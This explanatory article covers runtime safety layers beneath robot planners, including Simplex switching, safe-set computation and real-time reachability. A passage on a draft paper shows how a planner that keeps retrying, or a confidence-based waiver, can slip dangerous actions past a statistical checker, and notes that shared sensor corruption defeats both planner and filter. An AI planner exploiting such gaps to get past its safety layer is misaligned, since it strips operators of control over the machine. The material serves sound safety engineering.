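# Runtime safety layers beneath a robot's planner

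## What a safety layer under a planner does

A robot's planner chooses the actions the robot takes to reach its goals. It may be a program that searches through possible sequences of moves, a neural network trained on demonstrations, or a language model that turns an instruction into steps. A runtime safety layer is a much simpler mechanism between the planner and the machine that can block, change or replace the planner's commands while the machine is running. Engineers call this practice runtime assurance. They write proofs for the small safety layer instead of the complicated planner it supervises.

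Several fields invented the safety layer independently, so it has many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists sandboxing, active safety, emergency braking, conflict resolution and safety filtering, with applications in cars, walking robots, spacecraft, manipulator arms and air traffic control. The supervised component also has several names (advanced, nominal, unverified or complex controller), and in some of these systems it is a human.

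### Why engineers do not simply prove the planner safe

Verification, validation, assurance and certification are distinct, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements, and validation determines whether it meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence gathered during development, that the system works as intended. Certification determines whether a system conforms to the criteria or standards for its class.

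According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation requires evidence that any dangerous failure will occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long, so testing alone will not supply the evidence.

Planners are poorly suited to keeping a robot safe, partly because their run time varies. A planner that considers ten possible actions at every step faces ten billion sequences when it looks ten steps ahead, and a trillion at twelve. Good search methods skip most of these, but how many they skip depends on the problem, so an answer that takes a millisecond in one room may take a minute in the next. A robot rolling towards a wall has a hard deadline, meaning that a late response counts as a system failure, so a good average response time is not enough.

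The number of possible situations also makes a planner hard to verify. Sixty yes-or-no facts about a robot's surroundings give more than 10<sup>18</sup> combinations, even without position and speed. Learned planners add another difficulty, which Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Foundation models (large networks trained on broad data, including language models) are stochastic and open-ended. The properties that matter for safety also often depend on how perception, planning and the physical machine interact, so a proof about the network alone would not establish them. Some neural networks can be verified. Zheng and colleagues cite tools that handle networks of the size common in control and perception, as well as a closed-loop analysis of an automatic emergency braking system with a learned controller.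 But these results hold only for a stated set of inputs and a stated model of the vehicle, and they are still far from covering a large general-purpose model.

Finally, the software keeps changing, and a proof about one version of the planner gives little assurance about the next. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists the work that recurs when a manufacturer updates an autonomous car over the air: re-validation, checks for regressions, compiler re-qualification and new certification evidence.

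### The loop

An ordinary feedback controller works in a circle. Sensors measure the state of the machine, the controller computes a command from that state, the motors carry the command out, and the state changes. The safety layer enters the circle just before the motors. In each cycle it receives the measured state $x$ and the planner's desired command $u_{des}$, and it puts out the command that actually reaches the machine, $u_{act}$. Mathematically it is nothing more than a mapping

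$$(x, u_{des}) \mapsto u_{act}$$

with two aims. The first is to keep the machine within its safety rules. The second, which gives way to the first, is to keep $u_{act}$ as close as possible to $u_{des}$. As long as the planner's commands are harmless the two are identical, and the machine behaves as though the layer were absent.

A command that breaks no rule now can still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the wall. The layer therefore checks whether a command keeps the robot in the safe set, the states from which a known controller can keep the rules satisfied from then on.

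A flight over Arizona in May 2016 shows the loop at work, with a human in the planner's place. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually projects a recovery manoeuvre forward and compares its path with the terrain, a computation that does not depend on why the pilot has stopped flying. The system detected an imminent collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

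Designs differ in how they intervene. A layer can replace the controller, as in the Simplex architecture, where a simple verified safety controller takes over when the complex one would leave the safe set. It can correct the command, as a safety filter does by changing it as little as possible while keeping the system in the safe set. It can run reactions whose timing the system has guaranteed in advance, as the 1990s architecture CIRCA does while its planner is still computing. It can reject a request, as the execution control layer on the robots of the French laboratory LAAS does when a service call would break a rule about the robot's state. Or it can stop the vehicle, as mobile robots and on-board software that overrides a remote driver commonly do.

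Some systems combine these approaches. Zheng and colleagues suggest restricting single actions when a violation is local, and handing control to the safe controller when an assumption that the whole arrangement depends on has failed.

The loop can also run at more than one level of the control system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for unmanned aircraft with a monitor and a fallback at each of four levels, from the inner loop that keeps the aircraft stable up to the system that allocates tasks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a layer that checks whether a high-level driving command still leaves the vehicle able to complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget, which a collision check on the next few metres would miss.

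### Why the layer can ignore how the planner works

The safety guarantee does not depend on how the planner works. The machine executes only the commands the layer lets through, and the layer bases its decisions on the machine's state and the proposed command. The proof that those decisions are safe relies on the machine's physics, the limits of its motors and brakes, and the layer's own logic, so it holds for any planner, including future ones.

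This has two practical benefits, both of which Hobbs and colleagues emphasise. The proof does not get harder as the planner gets more complex, because it does not involve the planner's objectives. Engineers can also change the planner without repeating the proof.

The Robotarium, a remotely accessible robot laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, relies on such a layer. Outside users submit scripts that drive a group of small wheeled robots in a 12-by-14-foot arena. Checking every script beforehand would take the operators too long, so they treat each one as a black box and run a safety filter beneath it to prevent collisions. This is a favourable case because the planning uses a very simple model of motion, for which engineers can work out the safe set in advance.

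Is the argument as clean as it looks? Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, asked when a safety guarantee really does detach from the planner, and found that a common kind of checker breaks it. Suppose the layer runs a statistical test on each proposed action and wrongly admits a dangerous one 5% of the time. Suppose also that the planner, on being refused, proposes something else, as many modern planners do. If every proposal happens to be dangerous and the test errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through after $k$ attempts is

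$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. Nobody has attacked anything; the planner has merely kept trying. The inflation depends on how the errors relate to each other. If the test fails on all the proposals together or on none of them, retrying makes no difference, and if the failures never coincide, the risk can grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Either way, the 5% no longer describes the risk that the robot runs.

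Their remedy is to reverse the order of work. Before looking at a proposal, the layer computes the whole set of actions that it will accept, for instance every speed up to 0.4 metres per second, and then lets through only what falls inside. An error now means that the set contains an action that it should not, and that happens or does not happen once per decision, however many proposals the planner makes. Wan and colleagues prove that controlling this one error is both necessary and sufficient for a planner-independent limit on the chance of executing an uncertified action. Over a run of $T$ steps, the probability of breaking a safety rule is at most

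$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{\alpha}_t + \eta,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ bounds the chance that the accepted set is wrong at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the risk left over in the design-time proof, which covers the fallback. No term refers to the planner. One can swap it in the middle of a run, or substitute one built to defeat the checker, and the bound stays where it was.

The theorem assumes that the planner has no route to the motors except through the gate, and that the planner's own reports cannot loosen the check. A rule that waives the test when the planner reports high confidence amounts to a bypass, since a bad planner can always report high confidence. The theorem also assumes a single gate, so a robot with separate gates on its arm and its wheels would need a new analysis. The paper is a draft and contains proofs but no robot trials. The retry calculation is worrying even without trials,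 and it applies directly to language-model planners, which can easily produce another proposal.

A safety layer that is independent of the planner's design may still depend on other things the planner uses. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, the separation depends on the checker having valid constraints, meeting its timing requirements and failing for sufficiently different reasons than the planner does. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how the last condition can be violated. If the planner and the filter share a camera stream or map, corruption in that input can defeat both.

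Zheng and colleagues write that the safety layer under a learned controller is there to "constrain [the controller's] operational authority". However capable the controller is, its commands reach the machine only while the conditions that justify them hold.

### What the layer does not replace

Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to increase confidence in a system's safety, but they say it does not substitute for having some confidence in the supervised controller. This is slightly at odds with their claim that a properly assured layer guarantees safety whatever the controller does.

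The two statements are compatible because the guarantee covers only a mathematical model of the machine and the rules that someone wrote down. Real machines deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues concede that designers can rarely capture a system's entire state and all of its constraints in one description. A planner that behaves sensibly most of the time rarely exposes these gaps.

The risk that remains with a safety layer depends on how often the planner issues dangerous commands. Suppose a layer misses one dangerous command in 10,000. On average, the first miss would come after a little more than a year of continuous running if the planner issues one dangerous command an hour, and after 10,000 years if it issues one a year. The bound of Wan and colleagues is a worst case over all planners, and the risk under a decent one may be far lower.

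A safety proof can ignore the planner, but task success depends heavily on it. A robot that never hits anything may still never finish its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), on robot policies that map images and language to actions, explains that a filter that changes the robot's actions also changes which states the policy meets, and the policy's training may not have covered those states. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports this effect in experiments with policies that imitate demonstrated movements. A filter that pushed the robot away from unsafe states often left it in situations from which the policy struggled to recover. In simulation, a filter designed to keep the robot on its planned path achieved a 51% higher task success rate.

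Sometimes a system is better off without a safety layer. A layer costs money, adds parts that can fail, increases the evidence needed for certification and gives an attacker one more target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, and they doubt one is worthwhile in a system that is neither safety-critical nor mission-critical.

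### The questions a designer has to answer

Where a safety layer makes sense, its designer first works out which states are still safe, given the robot's motors, brakes and surroundings. The designer then decides whether a separate controller should take over at the boundary of that set, and how early it must do so, or whether a small correction to the command would be enough. The designer also decides which reactions run if a danger appears while the planner is still computing, and checks whether each can meet its deadline.

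If a robot's planner works by calling services, the designer has to decide which requests to allow in which states, and whether to generate the lowest level of software from a formal model instead of checking it by hand. Vehicles need a rule for when to stop before an obstacle or override a remote driver. A language model's plan has to be translated into a form that a checker can evaluate before the robot moves. To decide which kind of layer suits which kind of planner, a designer also needs to know what remains of the guarantee when a sensor, a processor or the layer's own code fails, how to test a mechanism that should almost never act, and what its service record can prove.

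## Working out which states are still safe

A safety layer needs a precise test for whether the robot's state, meaning the quantities that determine how it will move next, is acceptable. To build this test, the designer states plainly what must never happen and turns each statement into a condition on the state. For a robot driving straight at a wall, the state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$ towards it, and "never hit the wall" becomes $d \ge 0$.

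Hobbs and colleagues write every rule as a function $\varphi_i$ of the state that must not fall below zero. The constraint set contains all the states that break no rule at this moment:

$$C_A = \{x \in X \mid \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, M\},$$

where $X$ is the set of all possible states and $M$ is the number of rules. Take two aircraft that fly in formation at the same altitude and must stay 30 metres apart. Their joint state holds eight numbers, a position and a velocity in the plane for each aircraft, and the single rule is that the distance between them minus 30 must not be negative.

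*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), an early report on the Simplex architecture, used a coarser scheme that divided a machine's states into three classes. In mishap states, the machine suffers or causes damage or injury. Operational states are those the application needs to run correctly, and all remaining states are hazardous. The safety specifications exclude the mishap states, usually by setting limits on the operational ones. Crossing a limit triggers a protective device, as too much current trips a circuit breaker.

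Sha and colleagues also defined a safety margin, the shortest distance between the operational states and the mishap states. When states are discrete, the margin is the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and a mishap. A child-proof medicine cap adds one such state, because someone has to push the cap down before it will turn.

A margin measured as distance works poorly for things that move. A wall 2.5 metres away is no threat to a parked robot but may be too close for one rolling towards it.

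### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose the robot approaches the wall at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Braking at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, which here is 9/4 = 2.25 m. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage after the layer triggers them, the robot first travels 0.6 m at 3 m/s and needs 2.85 m in all.

If the robot is instead 2.5 m from the wall, it breaks no rule, and without the delay it would stop 25 cm short. With the delay, it can no longer avoid a collision. It is 1.9 m from the wall when the brakes act, and it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s. The highest speed from which it could stop in 2.5 m is 3.16 m/s without the delay and 2.79 m/s with it.

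The states from which the robot can still stop are those with

$$h(d, v) = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0,$$

where $\tau$ is the delay and the robot is moving towards the wall. The middle term assumes that the robot holds its speed during the delay. If the planner might command full acceleration in that time, also at 2 m/s², the robot would reach 3.4 m/s and need about 3.5 m. A designer who wants a guarantee that covers every possible planner has to use the larger figure.

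### Invariance

The general idea behind the example is invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a machine that starts inside the set and runs under that controller never leaves it:

$$x(t_0) \in C_S \implies x(t) \in C_S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0.$$

A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies within the constraint set ($C_S \subseteq C_A$). Simplex researchers call it the recoverable region. Whether a set is safe depends on the safety controller. If the controller only coasts, every state in which the robot is moving towards the wall is unsafe, however far away the wall is. If the controller brakes at only 1 m/s², the robot needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s.

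When the set consists of the states where $h(x) \ge 0$, the designer only has to check its boundary. Nagumo's theorem states that, for sufficiently smooth systems, the set is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any point where $h = 0$. In the wall example without delay, $h$ changes at the rate $-v + vb/a$, where $b$ is the braking the robot applies. If the robot is on the boundary, full braking keeps this rate at zero, and the robot follows the boundary until it stops at the wall. Any weaker braking makes the rate negative, and the robot leaves the set.

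A set is control invariant if at least one controller can make it forward invariant within the limits of the machine's motors and brakes. The largest control invariant subset of the constraint set is the viability kernel. If the robot's state is outside the kernel, no controller can prevent a violation. The wall example is unusually easy because a single fixed rule, full braking, keeps the robot in the kernel from every state inside it.

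For most machines, nobody can specify the kernel exactly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) illustrates the usual situation with a Furuta pendulum, which hangs from a motor-driven rotating arm. The region from which the safety controller can recover is generally unknown, so the designers estimate it and then define a smaller safe region inside the estimate. Without this margin, one bad command from the complex controller could carry the pendulum outside the estimate, and even outside the true region, before the next check.

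Overestimating the set of safe states is dangerous, while underestimating it causes needless interventions. Engineers have several ways to compute an estimate that errs on the small side.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ behaves like the energy of a machine under its safety controller. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the machine moves. A machine that starts where $V \le c$ therefore stays there, so every such region is forward invariant. The designer chooses the largest one that fits inside the constraint set.

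Consider a damped pendulum swinging through small angles, where $x_1$ is the angle and $x_2$ the angular velocity, in units that set the limit on each to 1. With a suitable unit of time it obeys $\dot x_1 = x_2$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_1 - x_2$. Hobbs and colleagues analyse the same equations for a damped mass on a spring, with the Lyapunov function

$$V(x) = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2.$$

As the pendulum moves, $V$ changes at the rate $-0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at rest. The region $V \le 1$ is an ellipse that extends to 0.92 in angle and 0.96 in angular velocity. It fits inside the square of permitted states, so it is a safe set.

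The ellipse covers 69% of the square. Some of the states it leaves out are unsafe. For example, a pendulum at angle 1 that is still swinging outwards immediately exceeds the angle limit. But a pendulum at angle 1 with velocity −1 is swinging back, and it overshoots to about −0.3 and settles without breaking either limit. $V$ is 2.1 at that starting state, so a layer that relies on the ellipse would wrongly treat it as unsafe.

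Lyapunov functions are easy to compute if the machine and its safety controller are linear. The search becomes a linear matrix inequality, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly, and the run-time check is one short formula. For a nonlinear machine, the designer usually has to use a linear approximation around the resting point or a harder search.

*Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why the resulting ellipsoids are pessimistic. The standard method admits only states where the safety controller's command stays below the motor's limit, although a machine can often recover with its motor at full power. The shape also leaves out a larger share of the space as the number of dimensions grows. By the volumes the paper lists, a ball fills 79% of the box around it in two dimensions,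 31% in four and 0.25% in ten.

### Barrier certificates

A machine can be safe without ever coming to rest. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues consider a water tank whose level rises and falls indefinitely as a controller switches its pump and valve. The tank has no resting point for a Lyapunov function to decrease towards.

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that satisfies weaker conditions. It is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state. It also never increases as the machine moves:

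$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}(x)\, f(x, \delta) \le 0,$$

where $f$ gives the machine's motion under its safety controller and $\delta$ is any disturbance within stated bounds. A machine that starts with $B \le 0$ can therefore never reach an unsafe state. If the machine switches between modes, each mode has its own function, and a further condition prevents a switch from carrying a safe state into an unsafe one. The tank needs this condition because its level jumps by one unit while the pump shuts down.

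The designer must supply the equations of motion in polynomial form, along with the starting states and the unsafe states. Software then searches for a polynomial $B$ by expressing the required inequalities as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Numerical error can make the search return a wrong answer, so Yang and colleagues check the result with Z3, a program that looks for a state where one of the inequalities fails.

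They describe certificates as potentially less conservative than exploring the state space. The evidence is thin, since their two case studies, the tank and a car that obeys a stop sign, have one and two continuous variables, though they cite other researchers who applied the same kind of optimisation to an industrial system with ten state variables. The method still depends on finding a polynomial of manageable size, and a failed search does not prove that the machine is unsafe.

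### Reachability computed in advance

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes a larger set certain to contain every state the machine could reach over a chosen period. A state is recoverable if no state reachable from it under the safety controller breaks a rule.

Designers can approximate this by simulating the safety controller from every point on a grid. Bak and colleagues calculated how long the simulations would take for a system with 11 dimensions. A hundred points per dimension gives 10<sup>22</sup> simulations, which would take 317 million years at a microsecond each. In one hour, a designer could run enough simulations for about seven points per dimension, or one every 51 degrees for an angle. The simulations would also leave the states between the grid points unchecked.

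Proper reachability tools close those gaps by tracking whole regions instead of points and always rounding outwards. Their main advantage is that they can handle nonlinear machines and machines with several modes. But the rounding errors accumulate over time, and nobody knows in advance how long a safety controller will need to overcome a machine's momentum. Yang and colleagues report that the computed region often grows without end when the time period is unlimited, and that even a computation that finishes can discard many recoverable states. The amount of computation also tends to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues therefore use barrier certificates to find the recoverable states and reserve reachability for the short interval until the next check.

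Storing the result is another problem. One tool cited by Bak and colleagues produced about 3 MB of output for ten time steps of a nine-variable biological model, which is a lot for a small onboard computer.

### Simulating the backup manoeuvre online

A robot occupies only one state at a time, so the layer can check that state alone. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and accepts the state if the simulation ends well. Hobbs and colleagues write the resulting safe set as

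$$C_S = \{x \in X \mid \phi^{u_b}(t; x) \in C_A \text{ for all } t \in [0, T], \text{ and } \phi^{u_b}(T; x) \in C_b\},$$

where $\phi^{u_b}(t; x)$ is the state that the machine reaches $t$ seconds after starting the backup manoeuvre $u_b$ from $x$. The backup set $C_b$ is a small forward invariant set that the designer knows beforehand. For the robot at the wall, the simulation covers 1.5 seconds of braking and $C_b$ contains the states in which the robot is at rest. A robot at rest can remain there, so 1.5 seconds of simulation are enough to show that the state is safe indefinitely. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but its designer can use a holding circle as the backup set, and a spacecraft can use a closed orbit.

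The method needs a fixed backup manoeuvre, an accurate model and enough computing time in every control cycle. It scales much better than a grid because it runs one simulation instead of covering the state space. When the surroundings change, the designer can update the simulation's parameters without recomputing a whole region. How conservative the method is depends mainly on the choice of manoeuvre. A layer that simulates only braking will reject a state where braking would fail but steering would succeed.

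Prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest computing a larger backup set offline to allow a shorter online simulation. The simulation also checks safety only at selected instants. A robot moving at 3 m/s travels 30 cm between checks 0.1 seconds apart, which is far enough for the checks to miss a table leg. A shorter time step reduces this risk, and a calculated bound on the motion between checks can remove it.

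### Real-time reachability

Bak and colleagues combined a Lyapunov ellipsoid, a region the designer has already proved safe, with reachability at run time. The machine may leave the ellipsoid if an online computation shows that the safety controller can bring it back without breaking a rule on the way. The computation only has to cover the time until the machine is back in the ellipsoid, rather than an unlimited period.

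The algorithm tracks a box that contains every state the machine could be in. The designer supplies a function that bounds how fast each variable can change anywhere inside a given box. From these bounds the algorithm calculates how far each face of the box could move in a short time step, moves the faces outwards or inwards by that amount, and repeats. If time remains before the deadline, it halves the step size and starts again, which usually gives a tighter box. The box is inaccurate over long periods, but because of the ellipsoid the algorithm only has to predict a short one.

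They tested the method on an inverted pendulum with four state variables and a limit on the controller's force, and compared it with using only the ellipsoid from the linear matrix inequality. The journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), reports that the verifiable region became "over twice as large". The 2014 slides give the improvement as 227%, against a best possible value of 247% estimated by simulation. These percentages could be the size of the new region relative to the old one or the amount added to it. Either way, the method verified more than nine-tenths of the region that simulation marked as recoverable.

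The researchers also ran the algorithm on ARM and AVR processors, which are common in embedded devices. This is good evidence that the computation fits on small hardware. They compared regions on only one machine, which had four variables, and boxes fit less well as the number of variables rises.

### Safety controllers designed for larger regions

The safe set depends on the safety controller, so a designer can also enlarge it by building a better controller. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) search for the controller and its ellipsoid of safe states together. They make the ellipsoid as large as possible within the permitted states, while requiring the controller to return the machine to its normal operating region before a deadline. They use the boundary of the Lyapunov ellipsoid as the barrier, which avoids a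 general search for barrier functions. That search is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case quickly).

The deadline determines how fast the Lyapunov function must fall. In each control period it has to lose at least the fraction

$$\alpha_{min} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_P}{r_S}\right)^{2/k},$$

where $r_P$ is the shortest distance from the resting point to the edge of the normal region, $r_S$ is the greatest distance to the edge of the permitted region, and $k$ is the number of control periods before the deadline. If $r_P$ is a quarter of $r_S$ and the control period is 20 milliseconds, a deadline of 2.5 seconds requires a loss of 2.2% per period. A deadline of one second requires 5.4%.

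Recovering faster takes stronger control action, which fewer states allow without a violation. For a simulated inverted pendulum, Adhikary and Dey found usable controllers with deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but a one-second deadline left safe regions too small to use. A one-second deadline was achievable for a simulated aircraft. They also produced controllers for several control rates, each with its own ellipsoid, which together cover more states than any one controller does.

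Their results apply only to linear approximations of the machines, and they have not tested the method on hardware. The derivation of the deadline also wrongly assumes that the distance from the resting point shrinks exactly in step with the Lyapunov function. In a long, thin ellipsoid the distance can shrink more slowly, so the formula alone does not guarantee the deadline. The trajectories in their plots did recover in time.

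Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, build the safe region while the robot drives. Their robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within one metre of it. How easily it can recover depends on the bend in the path, so a single region that holds for every bend is small.

One method does the heavy computation before the robot drives. For each safety controller, it first finds an ellipsoid around the path within which the controller can keep the robot on any bend. It then divides the possible sideways and heading errors into cells, and the possible bends into narrow ranges. For each combination, reachability analysis checks whether the robot returns to the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds without straying more than a metre. This takes about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.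 While the robot drives, the safety layer looks up the bends ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for all of them. Over 81,749 decisions on the robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within the 50-millisecond control period.

The researchers prepared two safety controllers, a slow one with a larger safe region and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulations with a deliberate steering fault and both controllers available, the layer left the complex controller in control until the robot was on average 0.44 m off the path, compared with 0.41 m with the slow controller alone and 0.39 m with the fast one alone. The second controller therefore added only a few centimetres. The layer also depends on a correct estimate of the bends ahead. The researchers found that averaging over a long window suppresses sensor noise but can underestimate a sharp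 turn, in which case the layer would accept unsafe states.

### How the set goes wrong

Because the guarantee covers only the modelled machine and the written rules, an error in either can make the computed set unsafe.

Ignoring actuator limits is one such error. Suppose the designer assumes that the robot at the wall can brake at 4 m/s² when its real limit is 2 m/s². The calculated stopping distance from 3 m/s is then 1.125 m. If the safety layer starts braking 1.2 m from the wall, the robot will hit it at about 2 m/s. A wet floor has the same effect even if the brakes are fine, because the tyres can no longer deliver the assumed deceleration.

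Delay causes similar trouble, as experiments by Jäger and colleagues show. Their model assumes the robot can change its speed and turning rate instantly. In the simulation built on that model, the layer predicted only one control period ahead, and none of 4,000 runs strayed more than a metre from the path. On the real robot, under the same kind of steering fault, the worst deviation with one-step prediction ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 m across settings. Predicting 15 periods (0.75 seconds) ahead kept the deviation below 0.69 m in every setting.

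The researchers attribute the difference to dynamics missing from the model, and they suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits. With a prediction of 12 periods, the layer kept a robot steered by a neural network within 0.41 m of an urban test path in three runs. They chose the longer prediction by trial, so confidence in the real robot comes more from those trials than from the offline proof.

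A rule list can also omit a hazard. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that must keep a minimum distance from another and must not run out of fuel. If the designer writes down only the distance rule, the safe set will include states in which the spacecraft keeps its distance by burning its last fuel, after which it can make no more corrections. Adding fuel as a fifth state variable, with a rule that it must not run out, removes those states. The omission is easy to make, and their tutorial itself leaves the fuel condition out of the formula for one of its two backup sets, the closed orbits, while including it in the other.

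The pavement robot's rule has a similar gap. It limits how far the robot may stray from its path but includes nothing about people. If someone is standing on the path, every state leading up to a collision with them satisfies the rule.

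## Switching to a verified safety controller: the Simplex architecture

The most direct way to use a safe set is to switch between the complex controller and a verified safety controller at the set's boundary. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. They wanted to upgrade control software in factories and weapons while those systems kept running.

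### Upgrades nobody dared to install

Sha and colleagues describe a factory whose research department had improved the yield and quality of a process on a pilot plant. Adopting the improvement needed only simple edits to the control program, but the factory never made them. The technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars. Another factory spent several times the price of a new machine connecting it to the old ones, because nobody could predict the effect on timing and engineers could only test safely during shutdowns.

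Weapon systems had a similar problem, because after the Cold War the military was commissioning far fewer new ones and had to keep the old ones current. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi add in *Evolving dependable real-time systems* that off-the-shelf components keep such systems affordable but let vendors decide when upgrades happen.

Simplex lets engineers replace software while the system runs, even if the new software has bugs. They start the new component beside the old one and feed it live measurements. The system monitors the new component's output without using it. Once the output settles, the system turns the old component off and the new one on. When several components change together, it waits until all of them are ready and returns to the old set if any switch fails. Upgrades can still leave the system with incompatible components, so in *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* Feiler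 and Li analyse the possible configurations offline and work out paths back to a consistent one.

In an early demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control program and added any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Sha's group at the University of Illinois later put a pendulum on the web for anyone to reprogram, according to Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which cover Sha's 2001 paper of the same title. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to an industrial machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors.

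### The upgrade paradox

The standard way to make a control computer reliable was to run the same program on three computers and use the majority's output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, which all three share. It also hinders upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the change has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the faulty output becomes the majority. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

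The Simplex architecture uses analytic redundancy, in which two components satisfy the same requirements but may produce different results. For example, a pressurised cabin and an oxygen mask both keep an airline passenger alive. A controller's requirements cover its inputs, its outputs and the state of the machine, but not its internal workings, so a new controller can use a completely different method from the old one.

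With this kind of voting, one of the three computers controls the machine while the others check whether its behaviour still meets the requirements. If a majority finds a violation, another computer takes over. Sha and colleagues proved that the switch happens within twice the longest sampling period after the violation becomes detectable, or 40 milliseconds if the slowest computer samples every 20. A single upgraded computer can take control and improve performance because it no longer has to agree with the others at every step.

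The same idea works on one computer. The complex controller and the safety controller are analytically redundant with respect to safety, meaning that both are designed to meet the same safety requirements, but only the complex one also has to perform well.

### One control cycle

In each cycle the sensors measure the state $x$, and both controllers compute a command from it. The decision module takes the complex controller's command $u_c$ and predicts the state $f(x, u_c)$ that it would produce one period later. If the predicted state is in the safe set $C_S$, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the safety controller's command $u_s$ goes instead:

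$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_c & \text{if } f(x, u_c) \in C_S \\ u_s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the machine is in the safe set now. If the complex command passes the test, the machine will still be in the set one period later. If the command fails, the safety controller takes over and, by the definition of the set, keeps the machine inside it. Either way, the machine starts the next cycle in the safe set, so the same reasoning applies again.

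*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, uses the example of a car driving at 3 m/s towards a wall 3 metres away. We can put the robot from the previous section in the same position, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s² without delay, a planner that requests an acceleration of 1 m/s², and a control period of 0.1 seconds.

| Cycle | State now | Predicted state under the planner's command | Stopping distance from there | Decision |
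|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 m, 3.0 m/s | 2.695 m, 3.1 m/s | 2.40 m | Allow |
| 2 | 2.695 m, 3.1 m/s | 2.380 m, 3.2 m/s | 2.56 m | Refuse and brake |

The robot starts braking 2.695 m from the wall, needs 2.40 m to stop, and ends up 0.29 m away. A decision module that checked only the current state would have allowed the second command too, since the robot could still stop from where it was. One period later, the robot would have had 2.38 m left and needed 2.56 m to stop, so it would have hit the wall at about 0.85 m/s.

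The prediction can be a simulation of one period if the model of the machine is exact, and a short reachability computation otherwise. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) also describes a method that needs less computation. It shrinks the safe set by the maximum distance the state can move in one period, then checks only the current state.

Learned components appeared in the switching rule as early as 1998. *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions* (Ferreira and Krogh, 1998) used neural networks to estimate where each controller is stable and how well it performs, and tested the rule on depth control of a submerged vessel. The paper gave conditions under which the whole system remains stable, but engineers must also verify the networks in the decision module.

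The switch is useless if the complex controller can prevent the safety controller from running. A program stuck in a loop could take all the processor time, and a stray write could corrupt another program's memory. Sha and colleagues therefore ran subsystem modules in separate memory spaces. To keep a runaway program from delaying the safety controllers, they proposed either counting the processor time each program uses or giving the safety controllers higher priority.

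### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, a complex controller that had proposed a dangerous command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. That works for testing an upgrade, but it would end a robot's mission at the controller's first mistake.

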